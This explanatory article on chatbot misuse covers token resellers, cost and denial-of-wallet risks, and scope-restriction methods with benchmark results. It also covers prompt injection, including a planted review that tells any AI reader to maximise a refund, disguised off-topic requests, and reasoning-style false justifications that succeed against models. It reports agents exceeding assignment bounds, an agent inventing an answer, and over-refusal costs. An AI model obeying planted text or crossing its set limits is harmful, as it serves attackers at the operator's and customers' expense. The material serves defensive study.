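Someone who wants free code from a shopping assistant has to type each request into the shop's chat window. Resellers automate this step and charge for it. Customers set their coding programs to send requests to the reseller's address instead of the model maker's. The reseller's software picks an account from a pool, forwards the request through it and returns the answer. The customer pays the reseller, and the bill for the model goes to the account's owner or remains unpaid.

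Many token resellers forward requests using one-api and new-api, which are legitimate open-source products (Willison, 2026, *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*). The fraud lies in how the resellers obtain their tokens, not in the forwarding itself. Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (2026) describes several methods. Some resellers repeatedly open new accounts to use the free credits. Others pay with stolen cards, or pay with their own and then have the bank reverse the charge. They also use poorly protected support chatbots and the servers behind consumer software with AI features.

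The shop's assistant could become part of such a pool. A programmer in another country pays a reseller for a coding model, and the reseller sends his question to the shop as if a customer had typed it. The assistant writes the program, the reseller passes it on, and the shop pays the model maker. Dezendorf's project worked the same way, except that he charged nothing. He also encouraged other developers to connect to the chatbots of other large companies.

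The evidence that resellers use support chatbots is limited. Hackaday and Willison both summarise the same investigation by Matt Lenhard, and Willison notes that its main source was a thread on a Chinese-language forum. Neither reports what share of the resold tokens comes from chatbots.

Free credits are better documented as a source of cheap access to models. Okta, a company that sells protection against fraudulent sign-ups, found more than half a dozen advertisements for such access. One service, Poison Claude, charged 5% to 15% of the official price per token. It told customers that it relied on bonus credits, such as the $100 that Amazon gives to new cloud accounts. A configuration error revealed that it had 881 users, 872 of them active. A second service, Ecomagent, claimed to use credits for start-ups and had nearly 970 users, according to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted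 Claude Access* (2026). These are small businesses, though Okta believes the Chinese-language market is much larger. Okta doesn't report that either service used support chatbots.

Besides price, buyers use resellers because many American models are unavailable in China and because a reseller can hide a customer's identity from the model maker. But the reseller can read every prompt, including any company code a programmer pastes in, and may sell what it reads or secretly substitute a cheaper model.

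Credential theft is a separate problem from misuse of the shop's assistant, although people often call both "token theft". In October 2026, attackers broke into OpenCode Console, a service that stores its users' credentials for AI providers. Users reported unauthorised charges from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). Someone with stolen credentials can use every model the account allows, whereas someone misusing the assistant gets only what passes through its prompt and filters, and the shop can end the misuse by changing its own product.

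### Why harmless requests can be a security matter

A request for a recipe harms nobody, so it isn't obvious why a security team should care about it. The argument that it should has five steps:

1. The product completes tasks outside its purpose for anyone who asks.
2. Its operator pays for this work, in money or in computing capacity.
3. Some people gain enough from it to do it on a large scale.
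4. On a large scale, it can raise the operator's costs sharply or deprive customers of the service.
5. A product that accepts harmless out-of-purpose requests also helps attackers to attempt harmful ones.

The tests on platform applications and the experience with Rufus support the claim that products accept such tasks, at least for products open to the public. The cost per request is less certain. Nik Kale, a security specialist whom CIO quotes, estimates that an ordinary support conversation uses 200 to 300 tokens and a request for a program more than 2,000, or roughly ten times as many. If p is the share of conversations outside the product's purpose and k is their cost relative to an ordinary conversation, their share of the bill is

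s = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

If 5% of conversations each cost 10 times as much as the others, they account for about 34% of the bill. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia similarly estimates in the article that 5% to 8% of conversations can account for a quarter or more of the bill. Neither man gives measurements from a real company.

Kale's comparison probably exaggerates the ratio for a product like the shop's, because the model also reads the system prompt and tool descriptions every time it runs. Zhang and colleagues paid $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. At those prices, if the shop's assistant reads 3,100 tokens before it replies, a 150-token answer about a delivery costs about 0.06 cents and a 2,000-token program about 0.17 cents. k is then 3, and the share of the bill falls to 14%. A thousand such programs cost $1.67, but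 a reseller who requests 100,000 a day would cost the shop about $5,000 a month.

Not every operator pays by the token. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner told CIO that most large organisations either pay a flat rate or run their own models, and he doubts that misuse will "break the bank". But a company that runs models on its own computers still has limited capacity, and work for strangers uses capacity that its customers need.

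The experts disagree about whether anyone would bother to use a company's chatbot for unrelated tasks. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group points out that people can use ChatGPT for free and calls a company's chatbot "probably the worst tool for this". Kale replies that free services soon limit complex requests, while support chatbots often have no limit and use more capable models. St-Maurice is probably right about single users, since opening a free account is easier than persuading a shop's chatbot to write code. The argument is weaker for a reseller, who needs a large supply and can automate the persuasion.

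Some attackers may send expensive requests to a pay-as-you-go service only to run up the victim's bill, which is called a "denial of wallet" attack. The blog post *lets burn some tokens* argues that most companies with pay-as-you-go chatbots have no budget alerts and no spending limit per user, but it offers no data. Willison has been cautious about putting his own applications online because he fears large bills. He wants model providers to offer strict caps that stop an application once it has spent a set amount.

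A cap of this kind limits spending, but it can let one user make the service unavailable to everyone else. If the shop's assistant stops after 100 euros a day, anyone who uses up that budget by nine in the morning shuts it down for every customer until midnight. Separate limits for each user make this harder, though an attacker can open many accounts. Zhang and colleagues warn that misuse of a public platform can slow it down for legitimate users, but neither they nor CIO document a case in which this happened.

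The idea of a foothold is the weakest part of the usual argument. St-Maurice imagines an attacker who gets code from a chatbot and wonders what else it will do. An unexpected program does show that the product's restrictions are loose, but not that the assistant can pay out 200 euros, which depends on the refund program. Zhang and colleagues describe the upgrade as an intermediate state before a full jailbreak, but their own results do not show such a sequence. The counts for each platform show that at least 37 applications completed a malicious task although they did not do tasks from 15 categories, so an application can be fairly narrow and still unsafe.

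A related worry, that criminals will use other people's products to reach a model, has better support. Lin and colleagues found 198 malicious projects on Poe and FlowGPT, another platform for such applications, and most of them used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The projects' creators had set them up on these platforms, so the study doesn't show that anyone got a shop's assistant to work outside its purpose. But it does show a demand for commercial models among people who want malicious code and fraudulent emails. If such a person used a shop's assistant instead, the requests would reach the model maker under the shop's account. The model maker might then suspend that account for someone else's misuse, and the shop would lose its assistant.

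### When a company might tolerate it

The opinion article *This problem might not need a solution* (2026) argues that companies may do best to ignore people who use their chatbots to get free code, because such requests may be rare and cheap, while every defence has drawbacks. For example, a strict token limit might block a customer who has booked a restaurant table for twelve and asks the restaurant's chatbot to check the whole menu against the dietary restrictions of seven people in the party. The request is long and uses many tokens, but a good answer could win the restaurant a loyal customer.

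Modern Retail reports Amazon's claim that 300 million customers used Rufus in 2025 and that it helped bring in nearly $12 billion in additional annualised sales. If one in a hundred of these customers had asked Rufus for a program, generating the programs would have cost about $5,000 at the GPT-4o mini price, or $500,000 at a hundred times that price. The $12 billion is sales, not profit, and Amazon has reason to present Rufus favourably. Even so, a restriction that drove away a small fraction of buyers could easily cost Amazon more than the programs would.

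This reasoning holds for occasional requests from ordinary customers. It also assumes the company knows how many of these requests it gets, and Gogia says few companies do. Most track the number of conversations and the total cost, but not whether a conversation had anything to do with customer service. Misuse appears only as a slow rise in the average cost, which looks much like the rise that harder customer questions would cause. A shop that wants to tolerate misuse would at least have to read a sample of its conversations from time to time.

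The reasoning fails when the requests come from a reseller's software, or when the answers could hurt someone. A list of places to buy dangerous chemicals costs no more to generate than a recipe, so its cost doesn't measure the harm. The shop has an economic advantage over resellers. As Hackaday explains, resellers depend on tokens that cost them almost nothing, so any obstacle that raises their costs encourages them to look for an easier target. A limit of 50 messages a day for each customer would hardly affect someone asking about a cracked kettle, but a reseller would need 2,000 accounts to send 100,000 requests a day.

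## Keeping a product to its purpose

A daily message limit makes the shop's assistant unattractive to resellers, but it will still write a program for anyone who asks once. To prevent that, the shop needs a scope restriction, which is any measure that makes a product refuse or ignore tasks outside its intended purpose.

Scope restriction is different from refusing harmful content. A request for a poem is harmless but outside the purpose of a bank's assistant, while a request for help activating a stolen card is on-topic but harmful. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, observe that models trained to refuse toxic requests still answer any other question, relevant or not. Model makers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests because these are dangerous in almost any product. But a request for a computer program is off-topic for a shop's assistant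 and central to a coding assistant, so the model maker can at most train a model to respect whatever scope a developer sets.

### Instructions in the system prompt

The easiest way to restrict a product's scope is to add a sentence to the system prompt that names the permitted topics and tells the model to decline everything else. Yet 43.41% of the public prompts had no constraints at all, and all of those prompts came from AgentBuilder. Among the applications that did have constraints, nearly 20% scored below 60 out of 100 on a scale by Zhang and colleagues that rates prompts by how many constraints they contain and how explicit those constraints are.

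To test the effect of such sentences, the researchers took an unrestricted prompt from one application and a well-designed prompt from another. They used the second as a model for improving the first, adding explicit limits on what the application may do. On each of four platforms, they built one application with the unrestricted prompt and one with the improved version. They repeated this procedure five times. The improved prompts reduced the number of out-of-scope tasks that the applications completed by between 5.3% and 80%, depending on the platform and model. The largest reduction was on AgentBuilder, where an application went from completing 15 of 21 types of out-of-scope task to completing 3. A 5.3% reduction would be equivalent to completing 18 types instead of 19.

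The same constraint worked much less well with Claude 3 Haiku on Poe than with Baidu's Wenxin model on AgentBuilder, so a developer can't tell how well a restriction will work just by reading it. The experiment shows that results vary between models, but it provides little evidence about which wording works best because it started from a single unrestricted prompt.

### How well models keep to a stated scope

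Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *OffTopicEval*. They define "operational safety" as a model's ability to accept or refuse requests appropriately when a developer has given it a specific purpose. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank's assistant that answers questions about checking balances, activating cards and general banking. Each prompt lists what the assistant may and may not do, gives a standard sentence for declining, and warns against attempts to override the rules.

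Each assistant then received three kinds of question:

- Fifty questions within its purpose, which ChatGPT-5 wrote. Three people checked them, and the researchers kept only questions that all three considered in scope.
- A shared set of 3,351 plain off-topic questions, taken from a standard collection of exam questions on subjects such as anatomy, law and physics.
- The same 3,351 questions in disguise. Llama-3.3 had rewritten each one to look like a routine task in that assistant's field, while keeping the question itself.

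With translations into Chinese and Hindi, this came to more than 220,000 questions for a model that took the whole test. If A is the share of in-scope questions a model accepts and R the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised off-topic questions, its score is

OS = 2AR / (A + R)

A model that refuses everything has A = 0 and one that answers everything has R = 0, so both score zero. The English results, rounded to whole percentages, were as follows.

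| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100 | 95 | 95 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99 | 98 | 63 | 89 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73 | 100 | 76 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97 | 99 | 37 | 80 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99 | 99 | 29 | 78 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65 | 98 | 93 | 77 |
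| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99 | 80 | 36 | 73 |
| Phi-4 (15B) | 95 | 84 | 28 | 70 |
| Qwen-3 (30B) | 85 | 82 | 24 | 65 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 74 | 94 | 18 | 64 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 98 | 57 | 35 | 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 8 | 78 | 60 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 100 | 70 | 4 | 54 |
| Ministral (8B) | 75 | 70 | 6 | 50 |
| Phi-4-mini (4B) | 67 | 35 | 41 | 49 |
| Gemma-3 (12B) | 93 | 39 | 11 | 40 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 100 | 25 | 2 | 24 |

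The twelve open models (those whose makers publish the model itself) had an average acceptance rate of 88%. On average, they refused 70% of plain questions and 26% of disguised ones. A sentence in the system prompt evidently stops many people who ask openly but few who disguise their questions.

The paper's conclusion that "all evaluated models remain highly operationally unsafe" is too strong, since Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on all three measures. Lei and colleagues argue that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for operational safety. They show one further disguise that got Claude Opus to answer a coding question and another that worked on ChatGPT-5. These examples show that the restriction can fail, but two are too few to estimate how often it does.

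The acceptance figures also need careful interpretation because the in-scope questions are multiple-choice, and few bank customers write that way. GPT-4o mini refused 35% of these questions, perhaps partly because they looked like an exam.

Lei and colleagues suggest that reasoning before the answer makes models easier to mislead, because the Qwen-3 models averaged 44 points with reasoning and 58 without. Their table gives mixed evidence for this. Two of these models have separate reasoning versions, and both scored higher than their ordinary counterparts, with 89 points against 65 for the 30B model and 79 against 51 for the 4B model. The 30B reasoning version is the best open model in the study, although the abstract names Mistral as the best.

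Longer system prompts helped up to a point. Llama-3.3 refused 18% of plain off-topic questions when given only the first of eight paragraphs, 85% when given six, and 71% when given all eight. The researchers report little effect on in-scope questions, which is true of Llama-3.3 but not of Mistral. As the prompt grew, Mistral's refusal of disguised off-topic questions rose from 7% to 77%, but its acceptance of in-scope questions fell from 91% to 72%.

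A single failure can also make an assistant less likely to refuse off-topic questions later in the conversation. The researchers gave an assistant for personnel questions a disguised off-topic question that its model was known to answer, then asked it other off-topic questions. Llama-3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions fell from 69% to 3%, and Mistral's from 93% to 29%. The earlier answer remains in the context window, where it serves as an example of how the assistant responds.

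Disguising a question also makes the answer less accurate. When the researchers rewrote the exam questions in the bank assistant's style, five models answered 12 to 14 percentage points fewer of them correctly. Someone who used this method to get free code from a shop would presumably get worse code too.

### Two reminders after the user's message

Lei and colleagues suspected that an off-topic message, which the model reads immediately before it answers, makes the model follow the system prompt less closely. They tried two remedies, in which the software adds a short text after the user's message. "P-ground" is an instruction to set the message aside, return to the system prompt and then respond. "Q-ground" is an instruction to first reduce the message to the shortest equivalent question, which removes the wording that disguised the request.

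| Model | Score without reminder | With Q-ground | With P-ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89 | 92 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80 | 84 | 71 |
| Mistral (24B) | 80 | 85 | 89 |
| Phi-4 (15B) | 70 | 89 | 87 |
| Qwen-3 (30B) | 65 | 83 | 92 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 64 | 58 | 51 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 54 | 77 | 95 |

Llama-3.3 gained 41 points from one added instruction of a few dozen tokens and still accepted 98% of legitimate questions. But P-ground made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse 43% of in-scope questions and Gemma-3 refuse 63%, and Mistral accepted only 19% of in-scope questions in Hindi. Both reminders require the model to begin with a yes or no, so part of the gain may come from having to decide before answering. A shop can try either reminder in an afternoon, provided it measures how often the model refuses legitimate questions as well as out-of-scope requests.

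The newest models in *OffTopicEval* date from 2025. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether more recent models, working as agents, stay within the boundaries of an assignment when crossing them would help reach the goal. Adherence ranged from 34.4% to 86.7% across eight models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ability and 35.6 points higher on adherence, but across all eight models the more able ones did not reliably stay within bounds. These percentages aren't comparable with those in *OffTopicEval*, because staying within bounds under pressure to finish a job is a different task from handling an off-topic question, such as a physics question put to a bank assistant.

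### Checking each message first

A product can also check the topic of a message before answering. The simplest version uses the same language model, either through an instruction in the system prompt or in a separate run that only labels the message. Some of the platform applications that Zhang and colleagues tested worked this way, including one that answered only messages about self-driving tours. They found that such checks are easy to get around, because wording that can manipulate the model's answer can also manipulate its check, and a message can mention a tour while asking for something else.

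A separate classifier is a small program that only sorts messages. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes one that Singapore's Government Technology Agency has used internally since September 2024. It takes the system prompt and the user's message together and estimates the probability that the message is irrelevant to the scope in the prompt. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the product declines the request.

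A new product has no real user messages to learn from, so the researchers used GPT-4o to generate more than two million pairs of system prompts and user messages, half of them with off-topic messages. They used only a small part of this data. On 17,201 held-out pairs, they measured recall (the share of off-topic messages a method catches) and precision (the share of its refusals that are correct).

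| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads both texts as one | 99% | 99% |
| Classifier that reads each text separately | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini labels the message | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-4o, instructed to refuse | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini, instructed to refuse | 91% | 85% |
| Measure of similarity between the two texts | 42% | 97% |

The classifiers take about 0.03 seconds per message on an older graphics card, so a customer wouldn't notice the delay. They also caught many harmful requests, since a request for something dangerous is off-topic in most products. The second classifier in the table flagged 99% of the harmful requests in one public collection and 86% of those in a set specific to Singapore.

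However, the tests used invented messages, which are tidier than real ones, and were mostly in English. The classifier also depends on the system prompt. If the prompt is "help the customer with anything", no message is off-topic. Because the classifier checks only the system prompt and the user's message, it would not detect an instruction hidden in a product review. Hidden instructions need different defences.

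### Changing the model itself

A developer with access to the model's parameters can try to build the restriction into the model. Yunis and colleagues compared several methods, mostly on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on permitted requests paired with good answers and unwanted requests paired with a fixed refusal. Preference training gives the model both an answer and a refusal for each request and trains it to favour the right one. A probe is a small classifier trained on the numbers the model computes internally while processing a request, and it leaves the model unchanged. "Circuit breakers" alter the model so that its internal numbers for unwanted requests no longer resemble the original ones, which makes the output incoherent.

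In one experiment, the permitted tasks were six kinds of work with text, such as summarising. Some of the unwanted requests were of kinds the model had seen in training, such as arithmetic, and others were of kinds new to it.

| Method | Permitted requests refused | Unwanted requests refused, kinds seen in training | Unwanted requests refused, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
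| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Every method improved on the system prompt for the kinds of request used in training. The last column, which covers other kinds, matters more to a shop because customers will ask for things the training examples didn't include. On those requests, fine-tuning did worse than the prompt alone, and the two best methods also turned away more legitimate requests. Fine-tuning did much better when the examples of unwanted requests were more varied, and Yunis and colleagues recommend it, along with probes, in that case. Circuit breakers were hard to adjust, and small changes in training could alter the result drastically.

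Fine-tuning worked less well for Lei and colleagues. They trained two models on 2,000 questions from ten assistants, and the score of Qwen-3 (4B) fell from 51 to 9. This is probably because Yunis and colleagues taught a model one fixed purpose, while Lei and colleagues wanted their models to keep to any purpose a system prompt might state, which is harder to learn from a small set of examples.

None of these methods removes an ability the way deleting code removes a function. Yunis and colleagues found that fine-tuning and preference training changed the model's internal numbers only towards the end of the input, and they suspect that attackers can exploit what remains. AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on a retrained GPT-3, also kept the model's general abilities. The tests used small models from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but a shop that rents a model still often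 cannot train it, and one that can must repeat the work when the provider retires the model.

### Fixed workflows and narrow formats

Ordinary software can make some decisions instead of the model, and users can't change those decisions by arguing with the model about its instructions. One application that Zhang and colleagues tested was an intelligence test that led every user through ten questions in a set order. Another turned whatever the user wrote into a picture. Neither answered everyday questions.

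A narrow format limits the form of the output more than its subject. The picture application will draw a kettle or a castle, though its developer may want only one of them. The shop could move refunds to a form with an order number and a list of reasons, where free text doesn't affect the decision, and keep the open chat for questions about products. The customer with the cracked lid could still ask the chat about other buyers' experiences, or for a poem, but the chat couldn't issue refunds.

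### What wrong refusals cost

Suppose the shop receives 100,000 messages, of which 2% are off-topic. It installs a filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. The filter blocks 1,900 of the 2,000 off-topic messages and 1,960 of the 98,000 legitimate ones, so more than half of the messages it blocks are legitimate.

The reason is that legitimate messages are so much more common. If q is the share of off-topic messages, r the share of them that the filter catches and f the share of legitimate messages it wrongly blocks, then

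precision = qr / (qr + (1 − q)f)

which gives 49% here. The same formula puts the results of Chua and colleagues in a different light. In a test where half the messages are off-topic, a recall of 95% and a precision of 99% imply that the classifier wrongly blocks about 1% of legitimate messages. If only 2% of messages are off-topic, its precision drops to roughly 67%. For GPT-4o mini as the labeller, it drops from 95% to about 28%.

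Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let H be the harm from one answered off-topic message and L the loss from one refused customer. The filter pays for itself if

H / L > (1 − q)f / (qr)

With the shop's figures, the right-hand side is 1.03, so an off-topic answer would have to do slightly more damage than a refusal for the filter to be worthwhile. At the price used earlier, 1,900 unwanted programs cost about $3. If only one in a hundred of the refused customers abandoned a purchase that would have made a profit of 10 euros, the shop would lose almost 200 euros. The filter is therefore not worth using for occasional requests for code.

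If a reseller finds the assistant and half of all messages become off-topic, the right-hand side falls to 0.02 and the same filter becomes easily worth having. A shop could therefore keep the filter ready and switch it on when the average cost per conversation rises.

Even at a rate of 2%, wrong refusals add up, because conversations usually contain several messages. If errors were independent, a customer who writes five messages would have a 9.6% chance of at least one wrong refusal. Wrong refusals can also be more common in some languages than in others. Mistral accepted 73% of in-scope questions in English but 49% in Hindi, so a restriction that seems mild to the developer may shut out customers who write in another language.

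The shop can reduce the damage by changing what happens after the filter flags a message. The assistant can list the topics it covers and invite the customer to rephrase, which takes her a few seconds, or transfer her to a colleague, which takes a few minutes of staff time. The shop can also adjust the filter's threshold. Lowering it catches more off-topic messages but refuses more customers. Chua and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to whoever runs the product, and report typical values between 0.4 and 0.6.

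### Testing a product against its scope

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, treats advice beyond a product's declared function as a separate risk category, alongside factual errors, privacy failures and others. Zhou proposes separate tests for each category, because a product that passes on factual accuracy may still answer questions it should decline. Some tests use requests that the product must refuse or redirect. Regression tests repeat earlier tests after every change, and also catch changes in behaviour caused by a new model or new documents. The plan is reasonable, but it is based on existing research and experience with one assistant in clinical research software, so there is little evidence yet about how many faults it finds.

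The experiments above indicate that the shop's own tests should include plain and disguised off-topic requests in every language its customers use, with some placed after the assistant has already answered an off-topic request. The shop should send each request several times because the model's output is random. Most of all, it should include legitimate questions, preferably real ones from its old correspondence. Fifty are too few, because if the assistant wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate messages, a test with 50 of them has a 36% chance of showing no error. With 149, the chance falls below 5%.

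### Who decides in doubtful cases

A customer who bought a pressure cooker from the shop might ask the assistant for a soup recipe that suits it. The request concerns a product the shop sells, but the assistant's description doesn't mention recipes. *OffTopicEval* doesn't help with such cases, because it kept in-scope questions only when all three checkers agreed, and its instructions for sorting exam questions were to count ambiguous ones as off-topic.

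If the shop's instructions don't cover recipes, the choice is left to the model, which may give one customer a recipe and refuse the next. The shop is better placed to choose because it knows whether recipes sell pressure cookers, pays for the answers, and will hear from the customer if a recipe goes wrong. The model maker knows none of this, and the customer knows what she wants but not what the shop has checked.

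A shop cannot foresee every doubtful request, but it can give the assistant a rule that covers many of them. The best rule is to consider what happens if the answer is wrong. Too much salt spoils a meal, but too much liquid in a pressure cooker can scald someone, so the shop might allow recipes but have the assistant take fill levels and cooking times only from the manufacturer's booklet. It might also allow a Polish translation of the returns policy but have the assistant add the deadline as a date taken from the order record.

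How close a question is to the product's subject is a poor guide to whether the product should answer it. Zhou gives the example of an assistant meant to explain how to configure clinical research software. A user may ask it which treatment a patient should receive. That question is much closer to the assistant's field than a request for a poem, but much more dangerous to answer. Even a correct answer could break professional or regulatory rules, so the developer is not free to widen the assistant's scope to include such questions.

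Models are also prone to answer without information when a question arises naturally in a conversation. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2025) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague for permission to delete several code repositories. The colleague replied with a question that the task had not provided for, and the agent told her "1-2 weeks" with nothing to base the answer on. When a customer asks the shop's assistant when the red kettle will be back in stock, the question is within the assistant's subject, but the assistant should say that it doesn't know unless it can look up deliveries.

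## Prompt injection, or data read as instructions

Scope restrictions deal with what customers ask for, but the shop's assistant also reads text that the customer did not write. When she asked about the cracked lid, it searched six reviews by strangers. Suppose a competitor wrote one of them. The review starts as an ordinary complaint about a kettle and ends with an instruction to any AI system that reads it to pay the customer the largest refund it can. The assistant refunds 20 euros instead of 15. The refund program accepts the amount because it is within the limit, and the customer, who never saw the review, has no reason to complain.

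### What counts as prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, such as this one, the instruction is in something the product reads while it works: a review, a web page, an email or a tool result. The attacker doesn't have to use the product, and the user is often the victim. In a direct prompt injection, the user types the instruction.

Direct prompt injection is harder to distinguish from ordinary out-of-purpose use, because a customer is entitled to tell the assistant what she wants. Her message becomes an injection when it overrides an instruction from the developer. If she asks for a poem and the system prompt contains no instruction about poems, her request is not an injection.

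| What happens in the shop | Prompt injection | Jailbreak | Outside the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer asks for a poem, which the system prompt doesn't mention, and gets it | No | No | Yes |
| A customer poses as the shop's programmer and gets a poem that the system prompt forbids | Direct | No | Yes |
| A customer gets a refund for her own scratch by announcing that the returns policy has changed | Direct | No | No, refunds are the assistant's job |
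| A review makes the assistant refund 20 euros to everyone who asks about the kettle | Indirect | No | No, for the same reason |
| A review makes the assistant write messages that imitate a bank and ask for passwords | Indirect | Yes | Yes |

Other authors distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking differently. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, and Willison (2024) complained that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking. Under his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection targets an application that combines untrusted text with a developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking targets the model's own safety filters. A user can therefore jailbreak a model that has no developer's prompt, but cannot carry out prompt injection against it.

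By contrast, OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection and includes user input that changes a model's behaviour by accident. The 2026 edition is just as broad. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary, it counts any input, from a legitimate user or an attacker, that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, which taken literally includes the customer's request for the returns policy in Polish.

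Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, treat injection and jailbreaking as successive steps of one attack. Injection puts the attacker's text into the context window, and jailbreaking overcomes whatever would stop the model from acting on it. They count the developer's own rules among these obstacles, so the customer with the scratched kettle would be a jailbreaker by their definition. A statistic on "prompt injections" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

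### Why a database can be protected and a model cannot

The model computes each next token from the whole context c, which includes the shop's system prompt and the six reviews. The labels that mark the reviews as tool results are also tokens in c. Training makes them influence the output, but no part of the model checks a label and then prevents the text under it from acting as a command.

Prompt injection looks like an older problem called SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, a visitor types a fragment of SQL into a field meant for an order number, a badly written program pastes it into its own query, and the database runs both. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the query with a gap for the order number and supplying the visitor's text separately. What the query does is already fixed, so the database can only compare the text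 with order numbers, even if the text is a valid command.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C warns against treating the two problems alike. Databases process commands and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token. Developers can mark text as data or train a model to give it less weight, but these methods add a distinction between data and instructions that the underlying technology lacks. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy, as SQL injection does.

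A database can look up an order number without interpreting it, but the assistant has to interpret the kettle reviews to say whether other buyers had cracked lids, so the reviews' words must be able to change its answer. A parameterised query prevents the visitor's text from influencing what the program does. If the shop did the same with its reviews, the assistant could not answer the customer's question.

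### Measuring the separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, gave the problem a formal measure. They treat a model as a function g(s, d) that receives a task s and data d and returns a probability distribution over answers. They then add an unrelated instruction x, once to the data and once to the task, and measure how much the answers differ:

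sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

D measures the difference between two distributions, and E is the average over many examples. The score would be zero for a model that simply joined its two inputs, since it would behave identically in both cases, and high for a model that obeyed x when it appeared in the task but only processed it when it appeared in the data.

Nobody can compute this directly because there are too many possible answers. The researchers therefore chose instructions whose answer contains a telltale word. In one example, the task is to judge whether a text about a product launch sounds positive or negative, and the text ends with a question about what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" is unlikely to appear in the output unless the model has answered that question. Among the questions the model answers when they are in the task, the practical score is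 the share it does not answer when they are in the data. A second score, utility, is the share of questions the model answers when they are in the task.

| Model | Separation, plain | Separation, best prompt | Separation, fine-tuned | Utility, plain | Utility, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21% | 95% | not tested | 83% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 57% | 90% | not tested | 79% | not tested |
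| Llama-3 (8B) | 31% | 50% | 98% | 86% | 52% |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 44% | 63% | 93% | 83% | 17% |
| Average of seven open models | 38% | 53% | 96% | 68% | 50% |

Within a model family, the more capable model was often worse at separating instructions from data. Zverev and colleagues suspect that small models struggle to do two tasks at once, while large ones complete their assigned task and also carry out instructions in the data. Fine-tuning raised separation scores to nearly 100%, but Llama-2 then ignored most of the instructions it should have followed.

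GPT-4 scored much higher with a well-chosen prompt, though it was also used to help write the test set, which may have given it an advantage. Even at 95%, it still followed roughly 400 of the 9,160 instructions that its prompt had told it to treat as data. The plain scores are probably too low for all the models, because the researchers put the data in the user's message, and developers train their models to answer users. All of these models are now old, but *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes building the separation into a model's architecture, uses the same score and test set.

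A model can treat data as instructions even when there is no attacker. Zverev and colleagues set up a simulated email program on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, told it never to act on requests found in emails, and asked it to summarise some. One email, from a colleague planning a team event, asked the recipient to confirm receipt, and the model sent the confirmation.

### How a model tells who is speaking

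Labels evidently have some effect, or every injection would succeed. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, investigated why labels fail so often. They used probes of the models' internal numbers to estimate which source a model assigns to a piece of text. To train the probes, they put the same web text under each of five labels: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's own reasoning. Because only the label differed, the probes could learn only the label's effect on those numbers.

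The researchers then relabelled real users' messages as tool output, roughly as happens in an indirect injection. In four open models, the probes still gave "user" a probability of 76% to 88% and never gave "tool" more than 20%. The models represent text that sounds like a user's much as they represent actual user text, whatever its label.

This reading, available before the model had produced any tokens, also predicted whether attacks worked. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 injection attempts against an agent summarising a web page, keeping the planted command the same and varying only the text around it. The success rate was 2% among the attempts in which the command registered least as a user's and 70% among those in which it registered most.

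A second experiment makes it less likely that this correlation has another cause. The researchers wrote false justifications for harmful requests in the style of a model's own reasoning, and these succeeded 61% of the time. When they rephrased the same arguments in a different style, the rate fell to 10%. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones.

Ye and colleagues conclude that models which resist injections do so by recognising familiar attacks, not by keeping track of where text came from. Their evidence is good but narrower than their conclusion. They could probably look inside only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. For commercial models such as GPT-5, they measured how often attacks succeeded, which doesn't show what happens inside those models. If they are right, the shop cannot rely on the label "tool" to protect it from a review that reads like a customer's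 message.

### From a planted sentence to promptware

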